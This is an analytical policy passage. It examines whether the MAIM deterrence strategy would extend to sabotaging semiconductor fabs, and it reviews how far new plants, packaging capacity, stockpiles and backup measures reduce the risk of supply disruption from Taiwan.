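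The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the threat of nuclear retaliation that deterred the superpowers in the Cold War. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that under MAIM a state would act to stop a dangerous project, much as the United States has tried to stop Iran's nuclear programme, rather than retaliate afterwards. They hope this arrangement would last for some years, until countries could agree on ways to check each other's AI development.

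### What changes when the argument is about fabs

The 2025 paper mentions sabotage of fabs only once, in passing, and leaves it out of its list of escalating steps. For chip production, it proposes building fabs in the United States and treating advanced chips as an input that governments can control. Hendrycks and Khoja later wrote that a powerful state could cut off supplies of the best AI hardware for "months or years", which is plausible given recovery times after past accidents. But they gave this as one reason why AI projects are vulnerable, and did not propose attacks on fabs.

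Applying MAIM to fabs goes beyond the original proposal and changes who is harmed. A data centre running a dangerous project belongs to the rival, but the fab that made its processors is probably in Taiwan, and the same company's plants supply phone and computer makers around the world. *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis's essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which brings penalties even if the action succeeds. Sabotaging a data centre is mostly denial, while sabotaging a fab would be partly punishment, much of it falling on countries with no part in the project.

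Sabotage at a fab would also take effect slowly. Suppose a rival detects a recursion and all deliveries of new AI processors end four months later, once those already on the way have arrived. Computing power would otherwise have grown 2.6-fold a year. The project's loss depends on how long the recursion takes:

| Length of the recursion | Share of total computing lost over that time |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 3% |
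| 1 year | 22% |
| 2 years | 55% |

Even these figures overstate what a saboteur could achieve, since no single fab makes all AI processors and the project could take over machines from other users. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. If it is months, losing a fab would hardly matter. To slow the project this way, a rival would have to act a year or more before the recursion began, when the danger was still speculative.

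### Reasons to hold back

A saboteur that depends on the same fab would cut off its own chip supply too. China's economy would suffer more than America's if Taiwan stopped producing chips. Damage to one fab would cause a far smaller economic loss than losing them all, but China would still bear a large share of that loss.

Small sabotage is easier to hide, but it achieves little. Delaying every new AI processor by two weeks would reduce the world's stock of computing power a year later by less than 4%. A loss big enough to change the balance between two countries would mean late deliveries for many months. Customers would notice, and governments would investigate. They would suspect the few states with both the means and a motive, and might retaliate without proof.

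Retaliation for sabotage could be severe. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a cyberattack that was damaging enough. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The threat of nuclear retaliation applies most clearly to attacks on American soil, including attacks on TSMC's fabs in Arizona. It is less clear how Washington would respond to hidden sabotage in Taiwan.

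Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Both points apply even more strongly to fabs, because making chips looks more harmless than training a powerful AI system. But Rendall and colleagues say leaders might still take the risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

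*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes an older proposal, from 2022, in which Baum and colleagues suggested that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each credibly threatened to retaliate for attacks on essential infrastructure. This approach suits fabs better than MAIM does, since most countries want the fabs to keep running. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a clear American policy of this kind a significant gap and recommends committing in advance to specific responses, such as sanctions.

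### Reasons for temptation

The countries with the least AI to lose have the least reason to hold back. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's late-2025 review of the debate, suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it can't otherwise compete. Russia would also lose few AI processors if a fab in Taiwan stopped production. But it would still have to consider China, its most important partner, which would lose a great deal.

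According to MIRI's essay, sabotage could probably only slow AI development, partly because processors are spread over many sites under different owners. Leading-edge chip production is more concentrated, so each fab matters more. A rival that thought it couldn't stop hundreds of data centres might see the chip supply as easier to disrupt.

A saboteur might also hope to pass the damage off as an accident, because faults are common in fabs and investigators would find it hard to prove who caused one. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM works even if nobody can identify the culprit, since a government that expects sabotage has less reason to start a risky project. That holds for a data centre running one project, but less so for a fab, where engineers might blame an ordinary fault and the rival government might never learn that its actions had provoked an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja also want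 early, limited attacks to serve as warnings, which they can't do if they look like accidents.

### One supplier or two?

These incentives can be combined in a rough formula:

net gain from sabotage = chance it works × (value of the rival's loss − own loss) − chance of blame × cost of retaliation

Imagine that sabotage works half the time, the saboteur values its rival's loss at 20 points and retaliation would cost it 40. Its own loss is 16 points if both countries use the same supplier, and 4 if it has another. The net gain is then:

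| | 40% chance of blame | 10% chance of blame |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries use the same supplier | −14 | −2 |
| The saboteur has its own supplier | −8 | 4 |

With these numbers, a saboteur gains only if it has its own supplier and a good chance of escaping blame. But the result depends heavily on how much it fears its rival. If it values the rival's loss at 60 points, it gains in all four cases, even with a shared supplier. MAIM assumes that governments will feel this kind of fear as superintelligence approaches. Shared dependence might then fail to protect fabs when the rivalry is most intense, although sabotage would be less attractive by that stage because losing a fab takes effect slowly.

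The United States and China fall between the two rows of the table. Without Taiwan's output, China would lose roughly half of its new AI processors and the United States nearly all. A Chinese leader who cared only about AI might therefore be tempted to sabotage Taiwan's plants, but one who cared mainly about the economy would not, because Chinese factories need Taiwan's chips more than American ones do.

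The United States would lose few AI chips if China's own fabs stopped, so shared dependence does little to protect them. But the United States would also gain little from sabotaging them, since Huawei makes only about 3% of the world's new AI computing power. China could respond by threatening the fabs in Taiwan on which American AI depends. A country with its own supplier is less exposed to the loss of a shared one, but it could lose its own supplier too.

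Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to have its own chip supplier too. That would protect American AI from a war over Taiwan. But it would also reduce the mutual dependence that now discourages sabotage, because each country could then damage the other's chip supply with less harm to itself.

### Whose lead would sabotage freeze?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of advanced AI for themselves or to deny them to rivals. Sabotaging a chip plant can serve only the second aim. A country that is ahead would stay ahead, because sabotage cuts off a rival's supply of new processors but doesn't remove the ones it already has.

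In a simple example, a leader has 70 units of computing power and a follower has 10, and the same fabs supply both. Both stocks grow 2.6-fold a year while the fabs operate and stop growing if the fabs are destroyed, so the leader stays seven times ahead either way. The follower gains from sabotage only if the leader still needs more processors to build something dangerous. If that takes 180 units now and better software halves the requirement every year, the leader gets there in about seven months with steady deliveries, or about eleven if sabotage ends them after four months. Sabotage would therefore delay the leader by about four months, at enormous risk to the follower.

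The leader could also have a motive for sabotage if the follower were catching up. If the follower's stock were quadrupling each year while the leader's grew 2.6-fold, the lead would shrink from seven to one to about three to one in two years. If deliveries to both ended after four months, the lead would stay at about six to one, but the leader would have to give up its own growth. Export controls could slow the follower with much less harm to the leader, so a leader that can use them has little reason to damage a fab.

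A crisis over Taiwan could change these calculations. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race makes such a crisis more likely to become a war. Delaney notes that attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish once fighting over Taiwan began. By then, the United States and China might both expect to lose access to Taiwan's fabs anyway, so the fear of losing them would no longer deter either country.

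### Critics of MAIM and the authors' replies

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a rival would know when to act, because AI improves gradually, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of AI improving itself may already be visible in the work of AI coding agents, which suggests that the process might have no obvious starting point. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a military response, and no rival has taken the grid down. Rivals can therefore show restraint even when a threat is vague, though an attack on a power grid is much easier to recognise than a change in how a company does its research.

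Rivals may also be unable to see each other's progress, as Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous but say it would be dangerous in any AI race, and that the threat of sabotage would push countries to accept inspections. MIRI's essay, published five months before their reply, had already called the inspection argument circular, because a country can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't see and so can't use that threat to obtain the inspections that would let it see.

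Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND object that a country threatened with sabotage loses its AI programme whether it gives in or is sabotaged, so it may as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would still make racing slower and more expensive, and that a country that ignored repeated warnings would reveal its intentions. The objection is weaker for chip plants, because a country that lost its chip supply would lose much more than its AI programme. But the saboteur would often suffer too, which makes the threat less credible.

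Sabotage may also only delay a determined rival. Abecassis writes that in the tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but espionage, cyberattacks and strikes never stopped development. He admits the sample is small. A delay may be enough for Hendrycks and Khoja, who want to allow time for an agreement.

Delaney puts numbers on the theory. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he sees a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down:

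0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

These are one analyst's judgements, and raising each by ten percentage points would lift the result to about 39%. The estimate covers attacks on AI projects and the infrastructure they need, so it is only weak evidence of how likely anyone is to sabotage a fab.

Protecting data centres without protecting fabs could increase the temptation to attack fabs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, MAIM would depend on the threat of missiles alone, which would be very unstable. A country left with only that threat might attack its rival's chip supply as a less drastic choice.

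Researchers at RAND have proposed alternatives to threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes making American AI better able to absorb disruption, so that an attacker would have less to gain. This approach lowers the value of the rival's loss in the formula, and it works even if nobody can identify the attacker.

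### Would a few plants make an agreement easier to check?

Abecassis suggests drawing the red line at an earlier stage, such as making advanced chips or gathering processors in data centres. Inspectors could monitor these activities much more easily than research inside an AI company. A leading-edge fab is a huge building that takes years to complete, and only a few companies can run one. Rivals could detect a new fab long before it made any chips, which would avoid the circularity in MAIM. He acknowledges that such limits would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

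Countries may want assurances about each other's AI development even if they don't trust each other. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that states would want to show, and be shown, that AI development won't upset the balance of power or undermine nuclear deterrence. It proposes building guarantees into the hardware. Concentrating production in a few plants would make this easier, because a handful of manufacturers could add the feature to nearly every new AI processor.

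Counting chips at the fab would still leave gaps. The world is on course to add about 32 million H100-equivalents of computing power in 2026. If inspectors missed 2% of production on that scale, 640,000 H100-equivalents could disappear, about as many as Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Inspectors would have to follow processors after they left the plant and find out what the roughly 52 million H100-equivalents installed by the end of the year were doing. They also couldn't find every relevant fab by tracking EUV machines, because SMIC makes Huawei's AI processors without them.

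China would also have to agree to inspections at its own fabs and trust inspections in Taiwan, whose government it doesn't recognise. It would have a further reason to refuse a limit on new chips alone, which would freeze the American lead at about seven to one, much as losing the fabs would. China would therefore probably want limits on existing processors as well.

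## How far can new plants, stockpiles and repair plans reduce the risk?

Of these measures, only new plants outside Taiwan could replace much of the island's output in a long crisis. They will do little for the supply of AI processors, though, until advanced packaging plants open in the United States, probably in 2028 or 2029. Stockpiles of materials and parts can cover supply gaps of weeks or months. Backup power and repair plans mainly limit the damage from accidents and short power cuts. None of these measures helps much if every plant depends on the same supplier and that supplier fails.

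### Working plants and announced ones

TSMC's plan for Arizona covers ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, at a cost of $265 billion. Only one fab is in volume production (IBTimes UK, *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase*, 2026). When work on the fifth began on 4 December 2026, President Trump put the total cost at $365 billion. TSMC said afterwards that it was still $265 billion, according to People News' *台積電赴美新局》川普喊3650億美元、首批1.4奈米美製 台積電揭真實布局*.

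Even the lower figure, $265 billion, will take years to spend. TSMC expects to invest $60 billion to $64 billion worldwide in 2026. If it spent half that amount in Arizona every year, the $265 billion would last more than eight years. TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026) puts the cost of a 2 nm fab at $25 billion to $35 billion, so the $100 billion that TSMC added in July would pay for three or four. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei gave no dates for them and said the schedule would depend on the market. Finance chief Wendell Huang also named the supply of construction workers and local infrastructure as physical limits, according to Mail.ru.

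| Plant | Process | Volume production | Main customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 4 nm | Since late 2024 | Apple, AMD, Nvidia |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 3 nm | Third quarter of 2027 | American chip designers |
| TSMC Arizona, third fab | 2 nm and A16 | By 2030, perhaps 2028 | American chip designers |
| TSMC Kumamoto, first fab | 12 to 28 nm | Since late 2024 | Sony, Denso |
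| TSMC Kumamoto, second fab | 3 nm | 2028 | Not announced |
| TSMC Dresden | 12 to 28 nm | Depends on demand | Bosch, Infineon, NXP |
| Intel Arizona, newest fab | 18A, a rival to 2 nm | Since late 2025 | Mostly Intel itself |
| Samsung Taylor, Texas | 2 nm | Planned for 2026 | Tesla |
| Rapidus, Hokkaido | 2 nm | Planned for 2027 | Still seeking large orders |

The last three rows show the situation at the end of 2025. By then, Samsung had postponed the opening of its Taylor plant by about two years. Rapidus, a Japanese company that the government and large firms set up in 2022, had made trial transistors but had never produced chips in volume.

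The dates for TSMC's plants have also changed, sometimes to earlier ones. In January 2026 TSMC moved volume production at its second Arizona fab from 2028 to the second half of 2027, according to LatestLY's *TSMC Advances Arizona Fab 2 Mass Production to Second Half of 2027* (2026). Its official target for the third fab is the end of the decade, but Chen reports that machines should start arriving there in September 2027. If installation takes about as long as at the second fab, production could begin in the second half of 2028.

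Companies rarely publish the monthly output of a single plant. In 2022 TSMC expected its first two Arizona fabs to make more than 600,000 wafers a year combined, or 50,000 a month. Its target for the 3 nm process alone is 165,000 a month. It planned 55,000 a month for the first Kumamoto fab and 40,000 for Dresden, but neither plant can make the logic chips in an AI processor.

Customers' chip volumes give a rough idea of the first Arizona fab's present size. Tim Cook expects it to make more than 100 million chips for Apple in 2026, and AMD's Lisa Su says her company has shipped millions of server processors from there, according to Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026). If each wafer yielded 500 working phone-sized chips, Apple's order would take about 17,000 wafers a month. Apple's chips differ in size, so the true number could be well above or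 below this.

TSMC is also still building in Taiwan. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC's A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) counts nearly 20 plants in development, 13 in Taiwan and five or six abroad. Taiwan therefore has about 70% of the new plants, close to its present share of advanced capacity. The comparison is rough because some of the plants will do packaging and the fabs differ in size, but it suggests that the Arizona programme could add a lot of American capacity without making the world much less dependent on Taiwan.

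Plans for Texas are even less certain. TSMC has told officials there that its decision on whether to build a fab depends partly on a property tax cut, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026). It has also discussed using part of Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip complex. Wei insists that TSMC would have to run any fab it used there, but Musk intends Terafab to operate independently.

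### Why Arizona's AI chips still go to Taiwan

The first Nvidia GB300 processors made in Arizona were flown to Taiwan for packaging in July 2026 (Saleem, 2026, *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*). TSMC does all of its advanced packaging in Taiwan, according to a CNBC report cited in La Tercera's *Por qué los chips para IA fabricados en EE.UU. deben viajar*.

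Business News This Week's *The Missing Link in America's Semiconductor Revival Is Advanced Chip Packaging* expects American plants to take over this work in 2028 or 2029. That is plausible, since TSMC was still preparing the site for its first American packaging plant in July 2026. Amkor, an American packaging company, plans to invest at least $7 billion in its own plant. The same article says that the United States has no more than 3% of the packaging market and that the Trump administration cancelled $1.1 billion of funding for a packaging research centre in Arizona.

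Intel could provide an alternative sooner. It already does advanced packaging in New Mexico and Oregon and is looking for outside customers. The Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek is working with Google on AI processors that could use Intel's method. But a processor designed for TSMC's CoWoS packaging would need a new layout and new tests before Intel could package it, so Intel could not start packaging Nvidia's wafers as soon as a crisis began.

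AI processors packaged in Arizona would no longer have to pass through Taiwan, but they would still depend on shipments across the Pacific, because most high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from South Korea.

### The trade agreement and the 40% target

Governments have tried to speed up the move with tariffs, credit and subsidies. In January 2026 the United States and Taiwan signed a trade agreement that cut the American tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%, according to DonanımHaber's *TSMC, ABD’deki 165 milyar dolarlık yatırımını büyütecek*. In return, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government agreed to support them with another $250 billion in credit, according to Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). TSMC had already promised $165 billion by then, so the agreement may have added less than $250 billion in new investment.

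The agreement also rewards companies for building in the United States by exempting some of their imports from a separate tariff on chips. Under the US Commerce Department's published terms, a company can import up to 2.5 times the capacity it is building without paying that tariff, and up to 1.5 times once the plant is finished. A company that used its full allowance after finishing the plant would make one chip in the United States for every 1.5 it imported, so 40% of its American supply would be local.

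That happens to match the best-known American target, although officials and reporters have described the target in different ways:

| Version of the target | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Move 40% of Taiwan's supply chain | Closing plants in Taiwan, or building equivalent ones in the United States |
| Make 40% of the world's leading-edge chips in the United States | Building faster than Taiwan and South Korea for years |
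| Meet 40% of American demand from American fabs | Building enough for part of one country's needs |

Taiwan's government has called the first version impossible. The Stimson Center gives the third version, which has a deadline of January 2029, when Trump's term ends. It is the easiest of the three but still looks very hard to achieve in time. At best, TSMC would have two Arizona fabs in full production by then and a third just starting, while most of its capacity would remain in Taiwan. Intel's own production would help more with PC and server processors than with Nvidia's.

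Taiwan also requires TSMC's foreign fabs to stay two generations behind those at home, but whether they comply depends on what counts as a generation. When 3 nm production starts in Arizona in 2027, TSMC's newest processes in Taiwan should be 2 nm and A16, an improved version of 2 nm that TSMC places in the same family. Arizona will be two generations behind if A16 counts separately but only one behind if it doesn't, in which case the government will have to relax its rule or block the plan. Trump said in December that the fifth Arizona fab would make the world's first 1.4 nm chips, which would break the rule however generations are counted. TSMC has confirmed only that it plans to use that process somewhere in Arizona, without giving a date.

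The rule may matter less than it seems, because TSMC would probably still introduce its newest chips in Taiwan even if Taiwan relaxed the rule. Wei says in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that each new process needs close contact between the fab and the research staff.

The Pax Silica declaration is a wider attempt to protect the supply chain. It is an American-led statement of shared principles on AI and chips, which 14 countries had signed by April 2026. The signatories include the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which supply EUV machines, photoresist and HBM respectively. Taiwan had not signed, although it issued a joint statement with Washington supporting the principles. Germany, where Zeiss makes ASML's mirrors, had not signed either. Qatar had, but its helium supply was still interrupted when war reached its plants. The declaration might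 help governments agree on shared stocks or repairs, but it adds no capacity by itself.

### What the new plants cost

TSMC expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points in the next few years and by 3 to 4 points later. Its revenue for 2026 should be about $176 billion, so a reduction of 2 to 3 points would amount to $3.5 billion to $5.3 billion a year. By comparison, the US government has granted the Arizona project up to $6.6 billion in total and offered up to $5 billion in loans.

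Bloomberg Economics estimates that a year-long blockade of Taiwan would cost the world about $5.9 trillion. If new fabs abroad reduced that loss by 1%, or $59 billion, the chance of such a blockade would have to be above about 8% a year to justify spending $5 billion a year on them. If they reduced it by 10%, a chance of just under 1% would be enough. But TSMC and its customers pay most of the cost of these fabs, while much of the benefit would go to companies and countries that pay nothing, which is the main economic argument for subsidies.

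### Why a second plant may add little

Two plants protect each other well against local shocks, such as a fire or an earthquake. They don't protect each other against the failure of something they both need. Suppose each plant has a 5% chance of a long local stoppage in a given year, and there is a 3% chance that a shared supplier fails and stops every plant. The chance that all production stops is then:

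| Number of plants | No shared supplier | Shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 7.9% |
| Two | 0.25% | 3.2% |
| Three | 0.01% | 3.0% |

The second plant removes more than half of the risk even if the plants share a supplier, but the third removes almost none of what remains. At that point, a second supplier or a large stock of the shared supplier's product would reduce the risk more than another plant would.

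TSMC's fabs in Arizona and Taiwan both depend on ASML's machines and parts and on photoresist from a few Japanese companies. The Arizona fabs also rely on engineers and research in Taiwan. A contaminated chemical or a fault in shared software could affect both sites at once. In 2022, contaminated material affected two Japanese memory plants 600 km apart.

Shared inputs also limit how much the plants can make. An AI processor needs a logic chip, memory and packaging, and the fabs need materials, so the scarcest of the four sets the total:

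output = smallest of (logic, packaging, memory, materials)

The table uses invented numbers for a scenario in which Taiwan is cut off. It shows how many thousand AI processors a month each input could support in the rest of the world as governments and companies add capacity step by step.

| Step | Logic | Packaging | Memory | Materials | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One logic fab | 20 | 0 | 50 | 40 | 0 |
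| Add a packaging plant | 20 | 30 | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| Add two more logic fabs | 60 | 30 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Double packaging | 60 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Double materials | 60 | 60 | 50 | 80 | 50 |

Tripling logic capacity, by far the most expensive step, raises output by only half because packaging becomes the limit. For Nvidia's processors, Arizona is now in the first row. In a crisis, a new logic fab there would add nothing to their supply until a nearby plant could package them.

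Companies can also reduce their dependence on materials that all their fabs need. According to Observer, Reuters reported in October 2026 that TSMC had begun early talks with toolmakers about machines that use fewer rare earths. TSMC declined to comment. If the talks succeed, they would protect TSMC's new machines in every country against Chinese export controls, which building another fab could not do.

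### Stocks of materials, parts and chips

A stockpile can start to help within months, long before a new fab could. Its value depends on how well the contents keep and whether they are still useful when needed.

| Stock | How long it keeps | What makes it obsolete | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartz and gallium | Indefinitely | Little | Companies that use them, or governments |
| Photoresist | Some months, if cold | A new process or recipe | Chipmakers and suppliers |
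| Helium | Weeks in containers, years underground | Nothing | Gas companies, or governments |
| Spare parts | Mostly years | New machine models | Chipmakers and toolmakers |
| Simple chips | Years, if dry | Slow changes in design | Makers of cars and machinery |
| AI processors | Years | Faster processors | Cloud companies |

Materials are usually the cheapest things to stockpile. Akimitsu notes that many critical inputs make up so little of a product's cost that a higher price hardly matters, and that the danger is losing them altogether. Suppose TSMC spends $100 million a year on a material that keeps well. An extra six months' supply would cost $50 million, and financing it at 8% interest would cost $4 million a year. TSMC earned that much about every 13 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. Toxic or flammable gases would cost more to store safely, but expense is unlikely to prevent stockpiling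 of most materials.

TSMC has not said how many days its safety stocks of gases and chemicals would last. Its accounts show 87 days of inventory in the middle of 2026, worth about $12 billion at cost, but much of that must be unfinished wafers, so the figure is a poor guide to its reserves. TSMC said the increase from 80 days in the previous quarter came mainly from the start of 2 nm production.

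Spare parts cost more, and companies can't know which ones will fail. Sharing a stock reduces the number they need to hold. In the earlier example, a fab with 20 machines needed about ten replacement modules a year. Failures vary by chance, so it would have to hold 15 to be 95% sure of getting through a year without deliveries. Five such fabs would hold 75 modules if each kept its own stock, but only 62 if they shared one, for the same confidence. The saving is modest, and a shared stock wouldn't help in a blockade if the parts couldn't reach the fabs. For Taiwan, a common store on the island would be more useful than one in Arizona.

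How practical it is to stockpile finished chips depends heavily on the type. A carmaker can cheaply buy a year's supply of a $1 chip, store it dry, and avoid stopping production of a $30,000 car when deliveries fail. Because the carmaker itself benefits, it has good reason to pay for the stockpile.

Storing AI processors makes much less sense. Suppose buyers kept every new processor in a warehouse for three months before installing it. The world's computing power grows about 2.6-fold a year, so they would have 21% less of it than if they had installed each processor immediately. If deliveries then stopped, they could keep installing processors for three more months, but they would only catch up to the computing power they would have had without the warehouse. Chipmakers also can't make extra processors to store, because their newest production lines are already full. A small reserve could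 still be worthwhile for replacing failed processors, or for supplying hospitals or power grids that could not outbid a cloud company.

### Backup power, spare machines and outside help

Backup power protects fabs well during short outages but would be almost useless in a long blockade. TSMC uses about a tenth of Taiwan's electricity, or about 77 million kilowatt-hours a day. Diesel generators produce roughly 4 kilowatt-hours per litre, so running all its fabs normally would take about 19 million litres a day, or more than 600 road tankers. If keeping only the air clean and the controls working took a fifth of the usual power, the generators would still need about 4 million litres a day.

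That spending would be worthwhile for a cut lasting hours. If TSMC had to scrap a tenth of the wafers in all its leading-edge fabs, it would lose output worth roughly $3 billion to $5 billion, based on its sales in the second quarter of 2026.

But generators can't make up for a weak grid. Wei said in January that he was worried about whether Taiwan would have enough electricity for TSMC's expansion. The economics ministry replied that there was no need to worry and cited its forecasts for 2032 but gave no figures, according to LatestLY.

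Keeping spare machines is much more expensive. An EUV machine costs more than $200 million, and while the lines are full, leaving one idle also means giving up the chips it could make. TSMC can get some of the same protection more cheaply, because it is converting 5 nm equipment to make 3 nm chips and can shift some work between its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines. After an accident at one fab, it could use this flexibility to protect its most urgent orders, but that would leave less capacity for customers who buy older chips. Shifting work this way would not help in a blockade, because most of these lines are in Taiwan.

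Companies have often helped each other after accidents without a formal plan, as when up to 1,600 people a day worked to repair the Renesas plant in 2021. Companies could agree in advance who would lend parts, who would pay for damage and how to protect trade secrets when a rival's engineers entered the building. Such agreements would cost little and could take effect within months. But like the Renesas repair, they would work only if people and parts could reach the site.

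### Who gets the chips that remain?

In a severe shortage, someone has to decide which orders come first. Wei told investors in April that TSMC does not "play favorites among our customers", even though capacity is tight. That policy would be hard to maintain if most of its fabs stopped. Without a rule for setting priorities, the remaining chips would probably go to the companies that could pay most, mainly large AI and phone companies, or to customers a government favoured.

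Some governments can already require chip plants to fill certain orders first. The US Defense Production Act lets Washington give defence orders priority at plants in the United States. When the European Commission approved €5 billion of German aid for TSMC's Dresden plant in 2024, the joint venture that owns the plant accepted a duty to fill priority orders during a shortage. These powers cover different plants, and nothing obliges the governments to use them for the same purposes. Two countries could each withhold parts the other needed, much as China withheld gallium and germanium from the United States by banning their sale in 2024. An agreement between the countries that make logic chips, memory and packaging could prevent this, if they honoured it in a crisis.

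Priority rules can take effect immediately, but they can't make a plant produce chips that its equipment isn't able to make. The Dresden plant's older lines, for example, could not make AI processors. The first Arizona fab could switch from phone chips to AI chips if it had the designs and photomasks, but the wafers would take months to make and would then need a packaging plant that could accept them.
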